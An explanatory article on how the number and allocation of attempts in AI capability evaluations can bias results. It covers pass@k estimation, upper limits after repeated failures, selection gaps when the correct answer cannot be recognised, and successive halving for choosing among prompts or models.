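# Sampling AI Models under a Fixed Budget: How the Choice of Attempts Can Bias Capability Estimates

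## What an evaluator measures with a limited number of attempts

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. An evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, called a benchmark, and a grader (a program, a person or a second model) scores each answer as a success or a failure. Developers use the results to compare model versions, and laboratories and governments use them to judge whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon. A model may pass a task on one try and fail it on the next, so evaluators often run each task several times. Each independent run on one task is called an attempt. Attempts take time and money, so the evaluator must decide how many to give each task and when to give up on it, and that decision can change how capable the model appears.

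### Why one model passes and fails the same task

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token. In practice, answers vary between runs even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most likely token. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) attributes this to floating-point rounding, parallel computation, differences in hardware, and the way a server groups requests into batches. The results of an agent, a model that works through many steps with tools such as a file editor or a browser, can also vary because of outside events, such as a tool responding late.

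Small differences early in an attempt grow because every later step builds on the earlier ones. Bjarnason and his co-authors tested three models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems whose repairs are checked by automated tests. They used two scaffolds, the programs that give the model its tools and return the results, and ran the benchmark ten times under each setting, for 60,000 attempts in all. Attempts at the same problem often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens and ended in different repair strategies. The score from a single pass varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across the ten passes. *WatchPoint* (2026), a web development benchmark, shows similar variation on individual tasks: two identical runs at temperature 0 gave opposite verdicts on 113 of 980 tasks.

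Some current models perform much more consistently on some benchmarks. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra operated a computer on 50 tasks, five times each. It earned full credit in all five runs on 40 tasks, in only some runs on five, and in no runs on the other five. Results were less consistent in *Bank-World* (2026), where each model attempted 25 banking tasks eight times each. The model labelled Gemini solved 19 tasks at least once but none in all eight attempts. Even in *cua-speedrun*, GPT-6 Astra may be able to solve some of the five tasks on which it never earned full credit, because a model that solves a task on 5% of attempts would still fail all five runs about 77% of the time.

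### The single-attempt success rate and pass@k

The single-attempt success rate, written *p*, is the probability that one attempt at a given task succeeds. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, treat *p* as a fixed number that the evaluator does not know. The outcome can vary between attempts, but *p* stays the same. Its value depends on the model, scaffold, settings and grader, so changing the model or its prompt changes *p* on the same task.

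Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*. If attempts are independent, all *k* fail with probability (1 − *p*)^k, and what remains is the chance of at least one success:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^k

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) shows three programming tasks on which Codex had success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. On the middle task, all ten attempts fail with probability 0.83^10, or about 0.16, so pass@10, the probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, is about 0.84. Pass@10 is almost 1 for the easiest task and only 0.05 for the hardest, where a hundred attempts raise the probability of success to 0.39.

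For a benchmark, pass@k is the average of the tasks' individual pass@k values. Averaging *p* first and then applying the formula usually gives a much higher number, because it treats a mixture of easy and impossible tasks as if they were all moderately hard. Pass@1 is the average of *p*. Estimating pass@k from a finite set of results is a separate problem, for which Chen and his co-authors also supplied a formula.

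### How often, whether at all, and which is best

A company building a product on a model needs to know how often the model succeeds, because customers expect the first try to work. Milletarì and Kundu make average single-attempt success the central measure of practical performance for this reason. Pass@k would overstate the product's reliability. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that rebooks flights with a 70% chance of success per attempt. Its pass@3, the chance of at least one success in three tries, is about 97%, but its chance of succeeding on three requests in a row is 34.3%.

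An average success rate also doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft guidance from the US standards institute, distinguishes an agent that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails unpredictably. If the first agent always solves half of its tasks and never solves the rest, and the second has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt, both average 50%. With ten attempts per task, the first still solves half of the tasks, while the second solves nearly all of them.

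That difference matters for a safety threshold, a level of capability at which a developer has committed itself to stronger safeguards. The evaluator needs to know whether the model can succeed at all, because someone who misuses a model can often try again and may need only one success. The EU's code of practice for AI developers similarly requires elicitation (the effort to get a model to perform as well as it can) that matches the capabilities of potential misusers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Developers already score some dangerous-capability tests by whether the model succeeds at least once in several attempts. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) reports that Anthropic scored a set of challenges with pass@30, and that Google's Gemini team counted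 a challenge as solved after at least one success in 5 to 30 attempts, depending on its complexity. A challenge with *p* = 0.02 would count as solved about 10% of the time with five attempts and about 45% of the time with thirty.

No finite number of failures can prove that a model is unable to do something. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) therefore treats pass@k at large *k* as an indicator of whether a task is within the model's reach at all. An evaluator still has to pick a *k*, and the number of attempts a plausible misuser could make seems a better guide than convention. Pass@k also overstates the benefit of repeated attempts for a misuser who cannot tell a working answer from a broken one. Chen and his co-authors note that it corresponds to picking the best of *k* answers with the help of an oracle that knows the tests. A version of Codex produced at least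 one correct program within 100 attempts for 77.5% of tasks, but the researchers' best rule for choosing one program without running the tests picked a correct one for only 44.5%.

To choose between configurations (competing prompts, tool set-ups, scaffolds or model versions), an evaluator only needs to know how they rank. The evaluator can drop a prompt that does badly in its first few attempts, even with only a rough idea of its *p*. Successive halving uses this freedom by repeatedly discarding the worse half of the candidates and giving the survivors more attempts.

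Which setting or model is best still depends on the purpose of the evaluation. For one small model, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 gave the highest pass@1 and 0.8 the highest pass@100, because the more varied answers at higher temperature help when one success is enough. *Bank-World* shows a similar reversal between models. Grok solved 20 of the 25 tasks at least once in eight attempts and Opus solved 17, but Opus solved six tasks on all eight attempts and Grok solved one. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), therefore asks evaluators to decide on their purpose before they choose a metric. It also tells them to tune prompts on different tasks from those used for the final score.

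### Eight tasks and 240 attempts

The budget is the total number of attempts, number of tokens or amount of money the evaluator may use. It runs out quickly. In *Knowing When to Stop*, a UK AI Security Institute paper, Pilditch (2026) calculates that 200 tests of 1,000 questions each, with five attempts per question, require a million calls per model. He adds that one task in some agent benchmarks can use hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens.

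An allocation rule determines which task or configuration gets the next attempt. Bjarnason and his co-authors divided their attempts evenly, with ten on each of 500 problems per setting. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) instead ran a single task 52 times for each pairing of model and agent, to see the full spread of outcomes on that task. A stopping rule determines when to stop attempting a task, for example after the first success or after ten failures.

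Such rules are easier to compare when the right answer is known, so this example uses an invented benchmark where the reader knows the values of *p* but the evaluator does not. It has eight tasks and a budget of 240 attempts, enough for 30 per task if each gets the same number.

| *p* | pass@10 | pass@30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
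| 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average: 0.22** | **0.54** | **0.68** |

The model succeeds on 22% of single attempts, and it can solve seven of the eight tasks. To choose between two prompts for a product, the evaluator would need a second column of *p* and would only have to compare the two columns' averages. The last two tasks are included because they are hard to tell apart. Thirty attempts at the task with *p* = 0.01 yield no success 74% of the time, and the results then look the same as those of the impossible task. Even if the evaluator used all 240 attempts on that task, none would succeed about 9% of the time.

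Bias is the difference between an estimate's average over many repetitions of the evaluation and the true value. Noise makes single results scatter but averages out over repetitions. Whether an estimate is biased depends on what it is supposed to estimate. Suppose the evaluator gives every task 30 attempts and counts the tasks with at least one success. Over many repetitions, the count averages 5.46 out of eight, or 68%, which is the pass@30 in the table. The count is therefore an unbiased estimate of pass@30, but it underestimates the number of tasks the model can solve at all, which is seven, by about one and a half on average.

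An evaluator who stops after 30 failures doesn't know whether the model would have succeeded on a later attempt. Medical statisticians call this kind of result censored. When a study ends while a patient is still alive, for example, the researchers know only that the patient survived at least that long. The accurate record for the model is "no success in 30 attempts". Recording *p* = 0 would mean that the model can never succeed, which doesn't follow from 30 failures.

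### Dropping a task and cutting off an attempt

An evaluator can save money by dropping a task or by cutting off an attempt. Dropping a task means making no further attempts at it because of its results so far. Cutting off an attempt means ending it before the model has finished, either because the attempt has reached a limit on tokens, steps or time, or because a person or program predicts that it will fail.

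Cutting off attempts early changes the success rate *p* that the evaluator measures, because an attempt that would have succeeded late now counts as a failure. The evaluator learns less about a task by dropping it, but its *p* stays the same. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* makes the difference explicit by giving the budget two dimensions, the number of attempts *k* and the number of rounds *T* in which the agent may interact with its environment. If a task needs information that the agent can gather only over 40 rounds, a limit of 20 reduces its success rate to zero, however many attempts the agent makes. But a low limit also allows more attempts within the same token budget, so the evaluator has to weigh the two ways of saving tokens against each other.

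### When attempts are not independent

The formula for pass@k, and every figure in the table, assumes that attempts are independent and that *p* stays constant. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) states this assumption and names methods that violate it: a model that reflects on its earlier failures, code repair guided by error messages, and attempts to break a model's safeguards in which each prompt builds on the last. In one *WatchPoint* design, a simulated user comments on a failed first attempt before the second begins. An agent that keeps notes between attempts, or works in an environment that nobody resets, can also violate the assumption. If such an agent learns, its *p* rises from one attempt to the next, and a calculation from its first-attempt success rate will understate what it achieves in ten attempts.

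Attempts can also share a cause of failure, which pushes the error the other way. Suppose a tool that the agent needs is down on half of all days, and the evaluator makes all ten attempts at a task on one day. The agent succeeds on 30% of attempts when the tool works and never when it is down, so its overall *p* is 0.15. The formula gives a pass@10 of 0.80, but the true chance of at least one success that day is 0.49, because all ten attempts fail on half of the days. Something similar can happen if a provider changes how it serves a model partway through an evaluation, because the early and late attempts then come from slightly different systems.

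## Equal sampling and the pass@k estimator

Under equal sampling, the evaluator chooses a number of attempts, *n*, before seeing any results and makes that many attempts at every task. The evaluator then estimates pass@k from the number of successes on each task. The simplest method is to make *k* attempts and check whether any worked, but Chen and colleagues warned that scores computed this way can vary a lot between evaluations. They instead made 200 attempts at each task and used all of them to estimate pass@k for values of *k* up to 100.

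### Counting subsets

Suppose *c* of the *n* attempts succeeded, and imagine drawing *k* of the *n* results at random without putting any back. The estimate is the share of possible draws that contain at least one success:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. C(*n*, *k*) counts all subsets of *k* attempts, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) counts those that contain only failures. If fewer than *k* attempts failed, every subset contains a success, so the estimate is 1.

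Lee (2025), in *Statistics for AI/ML, Part 4*, works through a case with ten attempts, three successes and *k* = 5. Ten attempts have 252 subsets of five, and 21 of these contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or 0.917. The probability that five draws miss all three successes can also be calculated one success at a time. The first success is among the five undrawn results with probability 5/10. If it is, the second is also among them with probability 4/9, and if both are, the third is with probability 3/8. The product is 1/12, and subtracting it from 1 gives the same estimate. Software usually calculates the estimate as a product like this because binomial coefficients can be very large. C(200, 100), for example, has 59 digits.

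The estimator is unbiased. Any five attempts chosen without looking at the results all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^5, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^5, which is pass@5. The estimator is the fraction of all subsets of five that contain a success, so its expected value is also pass@5. The subsets overlap, but an average of unbiased estimates is unbiased even when they are not independent. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) gives the proof in this form.

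*CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of visual software engineering tasks, gave GPT-6 Astra and two other models three attempts per task and averaged pass@2 over all three pairs of attempts. A task with one success in three attempts contributes 2/3, since two of the three pairs include the success. Using only the first two attempts would also be unbiased, but it would throw away a third of the data.

The proof assumes that *n* is fixed in advance. It fails if an evaluator stops at the first success, because the number of attempts then depends on the results. The proof also assumes that *n* counts attempts, and a program is one attempt regardless of how many tests are run on it. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluations that use the number of test cases for a single program as *n*.

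Every attempt must also have the same *p*. This seems a safe assumption for plain repeated runs. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed five separate sessions in which a small Llama model attempted 500 mathematics problems 256 times each, and found that success rates on a given problem varied between sessions barely more than chance would produce. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports less reassuring results: 685 successes when Qwen3.8-Max attempted about 3,000 tasks once each, and 1,422 successes over three attempts. If the first figure belongs to one of those three attempts, the other two averaged about 370 successes each, and chance can't explain a drop of that size. Pass@1 would then be 23% from the first attempt and 16% from all three, and the estimator's assumption of a single *p* would be false. Comparing success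 rates by attempt number requires no extra attempts and would reveal such a drop.

### Why inserting the observed rate gives too low an answer

The plug-in estimate replaces *p* in the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^k with the observed success rate, *c*/*n*, and doesn't use the subsets. In Lee's example it is 0.832, compared with 0.917 from the subsets.

The smallest case shows the plug-in estimator's bias. Suppose *p* is 0.5 and the evaluator makes two attempts to estimate pass@2, whose true value is 0.75. The plug-in estimate is 0 if both attempts fail, 1 − 0.5² = 0.75 if one succeeds, and 1 if both succeed. These outcomes have probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, so the estimate averages 0.625. The subset estimator gives 0, 1 and 1 in the same three cases and averages 0.75.

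The bias arises because pass@k is concave in *p*, rising steeply when *p* is small and flattening as *p* grows. An observed rate *c*/*n* that is too high by some amount therefore raises the pass@k estimate less than one that is too low by the same amount lowers it. As a result, the estimate is too low on average, even though the errors in *c*/*n* cancel out. Simulations in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) confirm the bias.

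The bias shrinks slowly as the number of attempts grows. Chen and colleagues found that some of it remains even when *n* is more than five times *k*. They also point out that a model can seem better simply because the evaluator made more attempts. If two laboratories test the same model with different budgets and both use the plug-in formula, the one with the larger budget will tend to publish the higher score.

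On the invented benchmark of eight tasks, with 30 attempts each, the plug-in estimate of pass@30 averages 62%, while the true value is 68%. Most of the shortfall comes from the hard tasks. For instance, on a task with *p* = 0.02, the plug-in estimate averages 32%, while the true pass@30 is 45%.

An unbiased estimate can be further from the true value than a biased one. If exactly three of 30 attempts succeed on the task with *p* = 0.1, the plug-in formula gives the correct pass@10 of 0.65, while the subset estimator gives 0.72. But the subset estimator is correct on average over all possible results. This matters most when a score combines many tasks, because averaging doesn't remove a bias that the tasks share.

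### Fewer attempts than *k*

The estimator requires *n* to be at least *k*, since ten attempts contain no subsets of thirty. No other formula can remove this requirement without introducing bias. Suppose an evaluator estimates pass@2 from one attempt, reporting any number *a* after a failure and any number *b* after a success. The average report is *a*(1 − *p*) + *bp*, a straight line in *p*. But pass@2 is 2*p* − *p*², a curve that a line can meet at no more than two points. For every other value of *p*, the report is wrong on average.

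More generally, if *k* is larger than *n*, no estimate from *n* attempts has an average equal to pass@k for all values of *p*. The average of any such estimate is a polynomial in *p* of degree at most *n*, while pass@k is a polynomial of degree *k*. Walder and Karkhanis derive this result from a theorem Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1950.

So an evaluator with ten attempts per task has no unbiased estimate of pass@30. Any estimate requires a further assumption, such as Kazdan and colleagues' assumption about how success rates are distributed across tasks.

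### Why an estimate with *k* = *n* is noisy

At *k* = 1, the estimate is the observed rate *c*/*n*, with variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, which shrinks as *n* grows. At *k* = *n*, the only subset is the full set of attempts, so the estimate is 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. Its variance is (1 − *p*)^n × [1 − (1 − *p*)^n], which has no 1/*n* factor.

For the task with *p* = 0.02 and 30 attempts, the standard deviation of the estimate (the typical size of its error) is 0.026 for pass@1 and 0.50 for pass@30. The true pass@30 is 0.45, but the estimate can only be 0 or 1.

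Extra attempts beyond *k* make the pass@k estimate considerably less noisy. On the task with *p* = 0.05, the true pass@10 is 0.40. An estimate from ten attempts has a standard deviation of 0.49, and using thirty attempts reduces it to 0.26. Splitting the thirty attempts into three batches of ten and averaging the three pass-or-fail results would give a standard deviation of 0.28. The estimator does slightly better because it averages over all 30 million subsets of ten.

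For large *n*, Walder and Karkhanis give the approximate variance as *k*²*p*(1 − *p*)^(2*k* − 1)/*n*, which is largest at *p* = 1/(2*k*). For pass@10, the noisiest tasks are therefore the ones the model solves about once in twenty attempts, while tasks it nearly always solves add almost no noise.

Researchers have adopted rough rules in response for how many attempts to make. *QuestA* (2025) makes at least twice as many attempts as the largest *k* it reports. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) made 32 attempts for *k* up to 16 with one model and 128 attempts for *k* up to 32 with another, then calculated the worst possible standard error for each benchmark. The extra attempts make the estimate more precise, but *n* = *k* is enough to make it unbiased.

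Noise on single tasks also averages out over a large benchmark. With *k* = *n*, the standard error of the score due to random attempts is at most 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of tasks, which is 18 percentage points for eight tasks and about two for 507. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) used 507 business tasks with 20 attempts each and reported pass@20. GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.6-27B both averaged about 33% success on single attempts, but their pass@20 scores were 69.8% and 78.5%, with 95% intervals that did not overlap. A score with *k* = *n* can therefore separate two models over hundreds of tasks, even though it is a poor measure of performance on any one task.

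### What zero successes allow

When no attempt succeeds, the estimate is 0 for every *k*, and both variance formulas also give 0 if the evaluator inserts the observed rate. That makes the result look perfectly precise. An upper limit is more useful. The evaluator looks for the highest *p* at which *n* failures in a row would still happen 5% of the time, which means solving (1 − *p*)^n = 0.05. The answer is

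highest *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Carter and Woolson (2004) derived this limit in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* for small drug trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. The limit is 0.26 for ten failures and 0.095 for thirty. 3/*n* is a close approximation once *n* reaches about 30.

Since pass@k depends only on *p*, the upper limit on *p* gives an upper limit on pass@k of 1 − 0.05^(*k*/*n*). The table gives the highest values compatible with a run of failures at 95% confidence.

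| Attempts, all failed | Highest *p* | Highest pass@10 | Highest pass@30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.9999 |
| 30 | 0.095 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| 300 | 0.010 | 0.095 | 0.26 |

If all ten attempts at a task fail, pass@30 is still almost unconstrained. Even after thirty failures in thirty attempts, the upper limit on pass@30 is 0.95, as it is whenever *k* equals *n* and every attempt fails. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, GPT-5.4 failed all 20 attempts on 45 tasks, and its true success rate on each could still be as high as 0.14. With many unsolved tasks, the evaluator should also expect some of the limits to be wrong, because each has up to a 5% chance of falling below the true value.

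An evaluator can also work backwards from a claim to the number of failures needed to support it. Showing that *p* is below 0.01 takes 299 failures with no successes. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates that if the true *p* is 0.005, even 1,000 attempts will all fail about 0.7% of the time.

How much a run of failures should change an evaluator's mind depends on which rates are being compared. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a safety test with 520 prompts and no harmful answers. That result is about 14 times as likely if the true harm rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. The last two of the eight tasks, with *p* = 0.01 and *p* = 0, are also hard to tell apart. An evaluator who initially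 thought the two values equally likely should still give *p* = 0.01 a 43% chance after thirty failures.

None of this is possible if a publication gives only a percentage. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* notes that a reported 0% without the number of attempts or the rounding rule doesn't even establish that there were no successes.

### Thirty attempts at each of the eight tasks

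With equal sampling, the model solves an average of 5.46 of the eight tasks at least once. It solves five in about 42% of evaluations and six in about 39%. It solves all seven solvable tasks in only 9% of evaluations, and three or four in the remaining 10%.

The missed tasks are nearly always the hard ones. All thirty attempts fail in 74% of evaluations at *p* = 0.01, 55% at *p* = 0.02, 21% at *p* = 0.05 and 4% at *p* = 0.1. The three easiest tasks are solved in practically every evaluation. A typical evaluation therefore ends with two or three tasks with thirty failures each, although only one of them is impossible.

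The same 240 attempts measure average performance, or pass@1, much more precisely than pass@30. The pass@1 estimate has a standard deviation of about two percentage points around its true value of 22%, while the pass@30 estimate has a standard deviation of ten points around 68%.

Those figures apply when only the eight tasks are of interest. If the tasks represent a wider class of problems, the choice of tasks adds error that repeated attempts at the same tasks do little to reduce. Bay and Yearick estimate that, for measuring average accuracy over such a class, even 10,000 attempts at each mathematics problem provide about as much information as two independent attempts would. They recommend spending the money on more problems.

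Equal sampling also uses 60 of the 240 attempts on the tasks with *p* = 0.8 and *p* = 0.5. Five attempts at the *p* = 0.5 task would produce at least one success 97% of the time, so most of the other attempts at these two tasks are unnecessary if the goal is only to find out what the model can do at all. They are still useful for estimating pass@1, because the variance of a single attempt's result is highest at *p* = 0.5.

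### When nobody can recognise the correct attempt

Repeated attempts attracted attention partly because they raised early scores so much. In 2021 Chen and colleagues tested Codex on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one attempt and 70.2% with 100 attempts per problem. GPT-3, which had no special training on code, solved none with one attempt. These results are too old to be a guide to current models, but they prompted an objection that still applies, which is that a user who receives 100 programs, one of which works, has a solution only if they can find the working one.

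Chen and colleagues' best rule for choosing a program without running the tests was to pick the one to which the model gave the highest average probability per token. For one version of Codex, this rule achieved only about a sixth of the improvement possible with 100 attempts instead of one.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) calls this shortfall the generation-verification gap and defines it as pass@k minus the success rate after selection. The gap is zero only if the selection method always finds a correct answer when there is one.

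More attempts often widen this gap. On formal geometry problems, *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) found a gap of 22 percentage points with eight attempts and 31 points with sixteen. Bay and Yearick explain why this happens when the user takes the most common answer. With more attempts, this vote settles on the answer the model is most likely to give. If that answer is wrong, further attempts make the vote more certain to choose it, while pass@k keeps rising. In the 500 mathematics problems, at least one of 256 attempts was correct for 88% of problems, but the most common answer was correct for only 45%. The vote's accuracy had stopped improving after about 64 attempts.

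Letting the model write its own tests helps only partly. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) made 500 attempts at each task in several programming benchmarks and chose among them with CodeT, which relies on model-generated tests. On BigCodeBench, about 80% of tasks had a correct program among the 500, but CodeT picked a correct one for 55%. Even perfect use of the test results would have reached only 62%, because correct and incorrect programs often behaved identically on the generated tests. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) argues more generally that repeated attempts make a good answer more likely to appear but no easier to recognise. To recognise one, the user needs some other signal, such as running the program or checking the proof.

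The objection is strong when pass@k is used to forecast what an ordinary user gets, but much weaker when the task itself shows whether an attempt worked. Someone trying to break into a computer finds out at once whether an attempt succeeded, so pass@k is close to the right measure, provided that failed attempts take little effort and don't alert the defender. With a laboratory procedure for making a dangerous substance, however, each check may take weeks and use up materials. A misuser who can test only three procedures gains little from a set of a hundred that contains one correct procedure. For such tasks, pass@k at large *k* gives an upper limit on how much the model helps, and the evaluator would do better to measure success after selecting attempts by a realistic method.

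Graders also make mistakes, so the evaluator faces a version of the same problem. Suppose a task is impossible for the model but the grader wrongly accepts 1% of failed answers. Over thirty attempts, the chance of at least one false success is 26%, the same as if the model had a true *p* of 0.01. Errors that hardly affect pass@1 can therefore create apparent capabilities at large *k*. Tasks with only one or two successes carry the most risk, and a person can read each of those successes because there are so few.

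## Successive halving: finding the best is not measuring the rest

Equal sampling gives a hopeless prompt as many attempts as a promising one, which is wasteful if the evaluator only wants to find the best prompt. Mathematicians call this kind of search the best-arm problem, after "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. A player has a fixed number of coins to spend on several machines with unknown payout rates, and must then name the machine with the highest rate. For an evaluator, each coin is an attempt and each machine, or arm, is a configuration or a task.

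Audibert, Bubeck and Munos, in *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2010), judge a method by how often it names the wrong arm, regardless of what the player wins along the way. They compare this to a company testing cosmetics before sale, where only the quality of the final product matters. A trial for a severe disease needs different methods, because every patient who gets the worse treatment matters too.

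A fixed-budget method always produces a winner, even if the last two candidates are almost tied. *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* (Balagopalan, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with fixed-confidence methods, which continue until they can guarantee an answer at a chosen error rate. If an evaluator reports the best of eight prompts after 240 attempts, the choice doesn't prove that this prompt is better than the runner-up.

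### Dropping candidates one at a time or by halves

Audibert and his co-authors proposed a method called successive rejects. It has one round fewer than there are candidates, and at the end of each round the evaluator drops the candidate with the lowest observed success rate. With *K* candidates and a budget of *n* attempts, each survivor has had this many attempts by the end of round *j*, rounded up:

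(*n* − *K*) / (*L* × (*K* + 1 − *j*)), where *L* = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*K*

For eight candidates, *L* is about 2.22. With 240 attempts, each candidate gets 14 attempts in the first round, and the two finalists end with 53 each.

Karnin and colleagues published successive halving, which they called sequential halving, in 2013. It has fewer rounds:

1. Divide the budget equally among log₂*K* rounds, rounding the number of rounds up if necessary.
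2. Split the round's share equally among the remaining candidates.
3. Drop the half with the lowest observed success rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until one candidate remains.

Eight candidates need three rounds of 80 attempts each. All eight get 10 attempts each in the first round, four get 20 more each in the second, and two get 40 more each in the third.

| Final place | Equal sampling | Successive rejects | Successive halving |
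|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 53 | 70 |
| 2 | 30 | 53 | 70 |
| 3 | 30 | 35 | 30 |
| 4 | 30 | 27 | 30 |
| 5 | 30 | 21 | 10 |
| 6 | 30 | 18 | 10 |
| 7 | 30 | 15 | 10 |
| 8 | 30 | 14 | 10 |

Step 3 has two versions. *Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Reward Variances* (Lalitha, Kalantari and colleagues, 2023) describes the original, which ranks candidates using only the current round's attempts, so the final round compares two candidates on 40 attempts each. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Jamieson and Talwalkar, 2015) instead accumulates each candidate's results across rounds, so the final comparison uses 70 attempts each. Discarding early results seems wasteful when each attempt is expensive.

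Halving also suits parallel computing because an evaluator can start all 80 attempts of a round at once. It compares candidates only three times, while successive rejects compares them seven times.

### The error bound and its difficulty term

Lalitha and her co-authors quote the guarantee that Karnin and colleagues proved for halving:

probability of picking a wrong candidate ≤ 3 log₂*K* × exp(−*n* / (8 *H*₂ log₂*K*))

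The term *H*₂ measures how hard it is to find the best candidate. If the candidates are numbered from best to worst, and Δᵢ is the gap between the best candidate's success rate and that of candidate *i*, then *H*₂ is the largest value of *i*/Δᵢ² among all candidates except the best. Telling two success rates apart takes a number of attempts proportional to 1/Δ², so halving the gap quadruples the attempts needed. The factor *i* appears because *i* − 1 candidates are at least as good as candidate *i*, and each of them may need about as many attempts before the evaluator can safely drop it.

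Suppose eight prompts have success rates of 60%, 50%, 45%, 40%, 35%, 30%, 25% and 20%. The runner-up gives 2/0.1² = 200, and every other prompt gives less, so *H*₂ is 200. Audibert and colleagues show that the corresponding quantity for equal sampling is *K* divided by the square of the smallest gap, which is 800 here. In effect, equal sampling treats every losing prompt as if it were as close to the best as the runner-up. If all seven losing prompts had a success rate of 50%, *H*₂ would also be 800, and the theory would give no reason to expect a saving from halving. With only two prompts, equal sampling is the best method.

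There isn't much room to improve on this. Audibert and his co-authors imagine a player who knows all the success rates but not which arm has which. Unless some of the rates are very close to 0 or 1, they can be assigned to the arms in a way that makes even this player's chance of error shrink no faster than exp(−*cn*/*H*₂), for some constant *c*.

The bound is of little use for planning a budget. With 240 attempts and the eight prompts above, it limits the probability of error to 8.6, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Balagopalan and his co-authors show how to solve such a bound for the budget, and guaranteeing an error rate of at most 5% this way takes about 25,000 attempts. The equivalent bound for successive rejects gives about 2,800. Much of this difference comes from the constants in the proofs. Both figures are pessimistic, since about 130 attempts on each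 of the top two prompts would be enough to rank them correctly 95% of the time. The bounds are more useful for showing that the error falls exponentially as the budget grows, and that it falls more slowly when other prompts are nearly as good as the best.

Komiyama, Jang and Honda (2025) show in *Rate-optimal Design for Anytime Best Arm Identification* that both methods are within a constant factor of optimal in the worst case for a closely related difficulty term, although no method is best on every problem. Both methods require the evaluator to know the total budget at the start. The paper proposes a method called Almost Tracking that doesn't. It never drops a candidate for good, keeps all its data, and outperformed both older methods in the paper's tests. An evaluator whose budget might change partway through has reason to prefer it.

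The guarantee for halving covers only whether the last surviving candidate is the best one, and puts no limit on the error in the other candidates' scores. If the prompt with a 50% success rate drops out after ten attempts, its score has a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, compared with about six points for a winner with 70 attempts. The scores are also biased, because a candidate that drops out after an unlucky start gets no more attempts that could raise its score.

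Audibert and his co-authors prove that in successive rejects, with high probability, the observed gap between the leader and each dropped candidate is between half and one and a half times that candidate's true gap to the best. But for the eight prompts above, the theorem gives 95% confidence only with about 131,000 attempts. At realistic budgets, the lower scores in a table of all eight prompts from a halving run would show little more than why those prompts were dropped, even though the table would look like a set of measurements.

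### Savings when choosing prompts and models

For elicitation, poor measurements of the losing prompts are usually acceptable. With the eight prompts above, equal sampling would give the 60% and 50% prompts 30 attempts each, which puts the better one ahead about 78% of the time. Comparing them on 70 attempts each, as in the final of a halving run, raises this to about 88%. But halving also carries a roughly 5% risk that the best prompt falls into the bottom half after its first ten attempts. Giving every prompt the same tasks within a round reduces that risk, because no prompt does badly just from being given harder tasks.

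Several teams have tested such methods on language models. In *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations*, Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues (2026) used halving to choose among adapters, small sets of additional weights that specialise a model for a particular kind of work. For each of 48 tasks, they looked for the best of 48 adapters for a Llama 2 model, using up to 200 test questions per task. They compared halving with equal sampling at the same budgets, with 100 runs for each budget. Halving came very close to peak performance with less than half the budget that equal sampling needed.

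They measured success by how well the chosen adapter performed relative to the adapter trained for that task. A method that often picks the second-best adapter can still score close to 100% if the second-best is nearly as good. This is a sensible standard for someone who wants to use the adapter, but it doesn't show how often halving found the best one.

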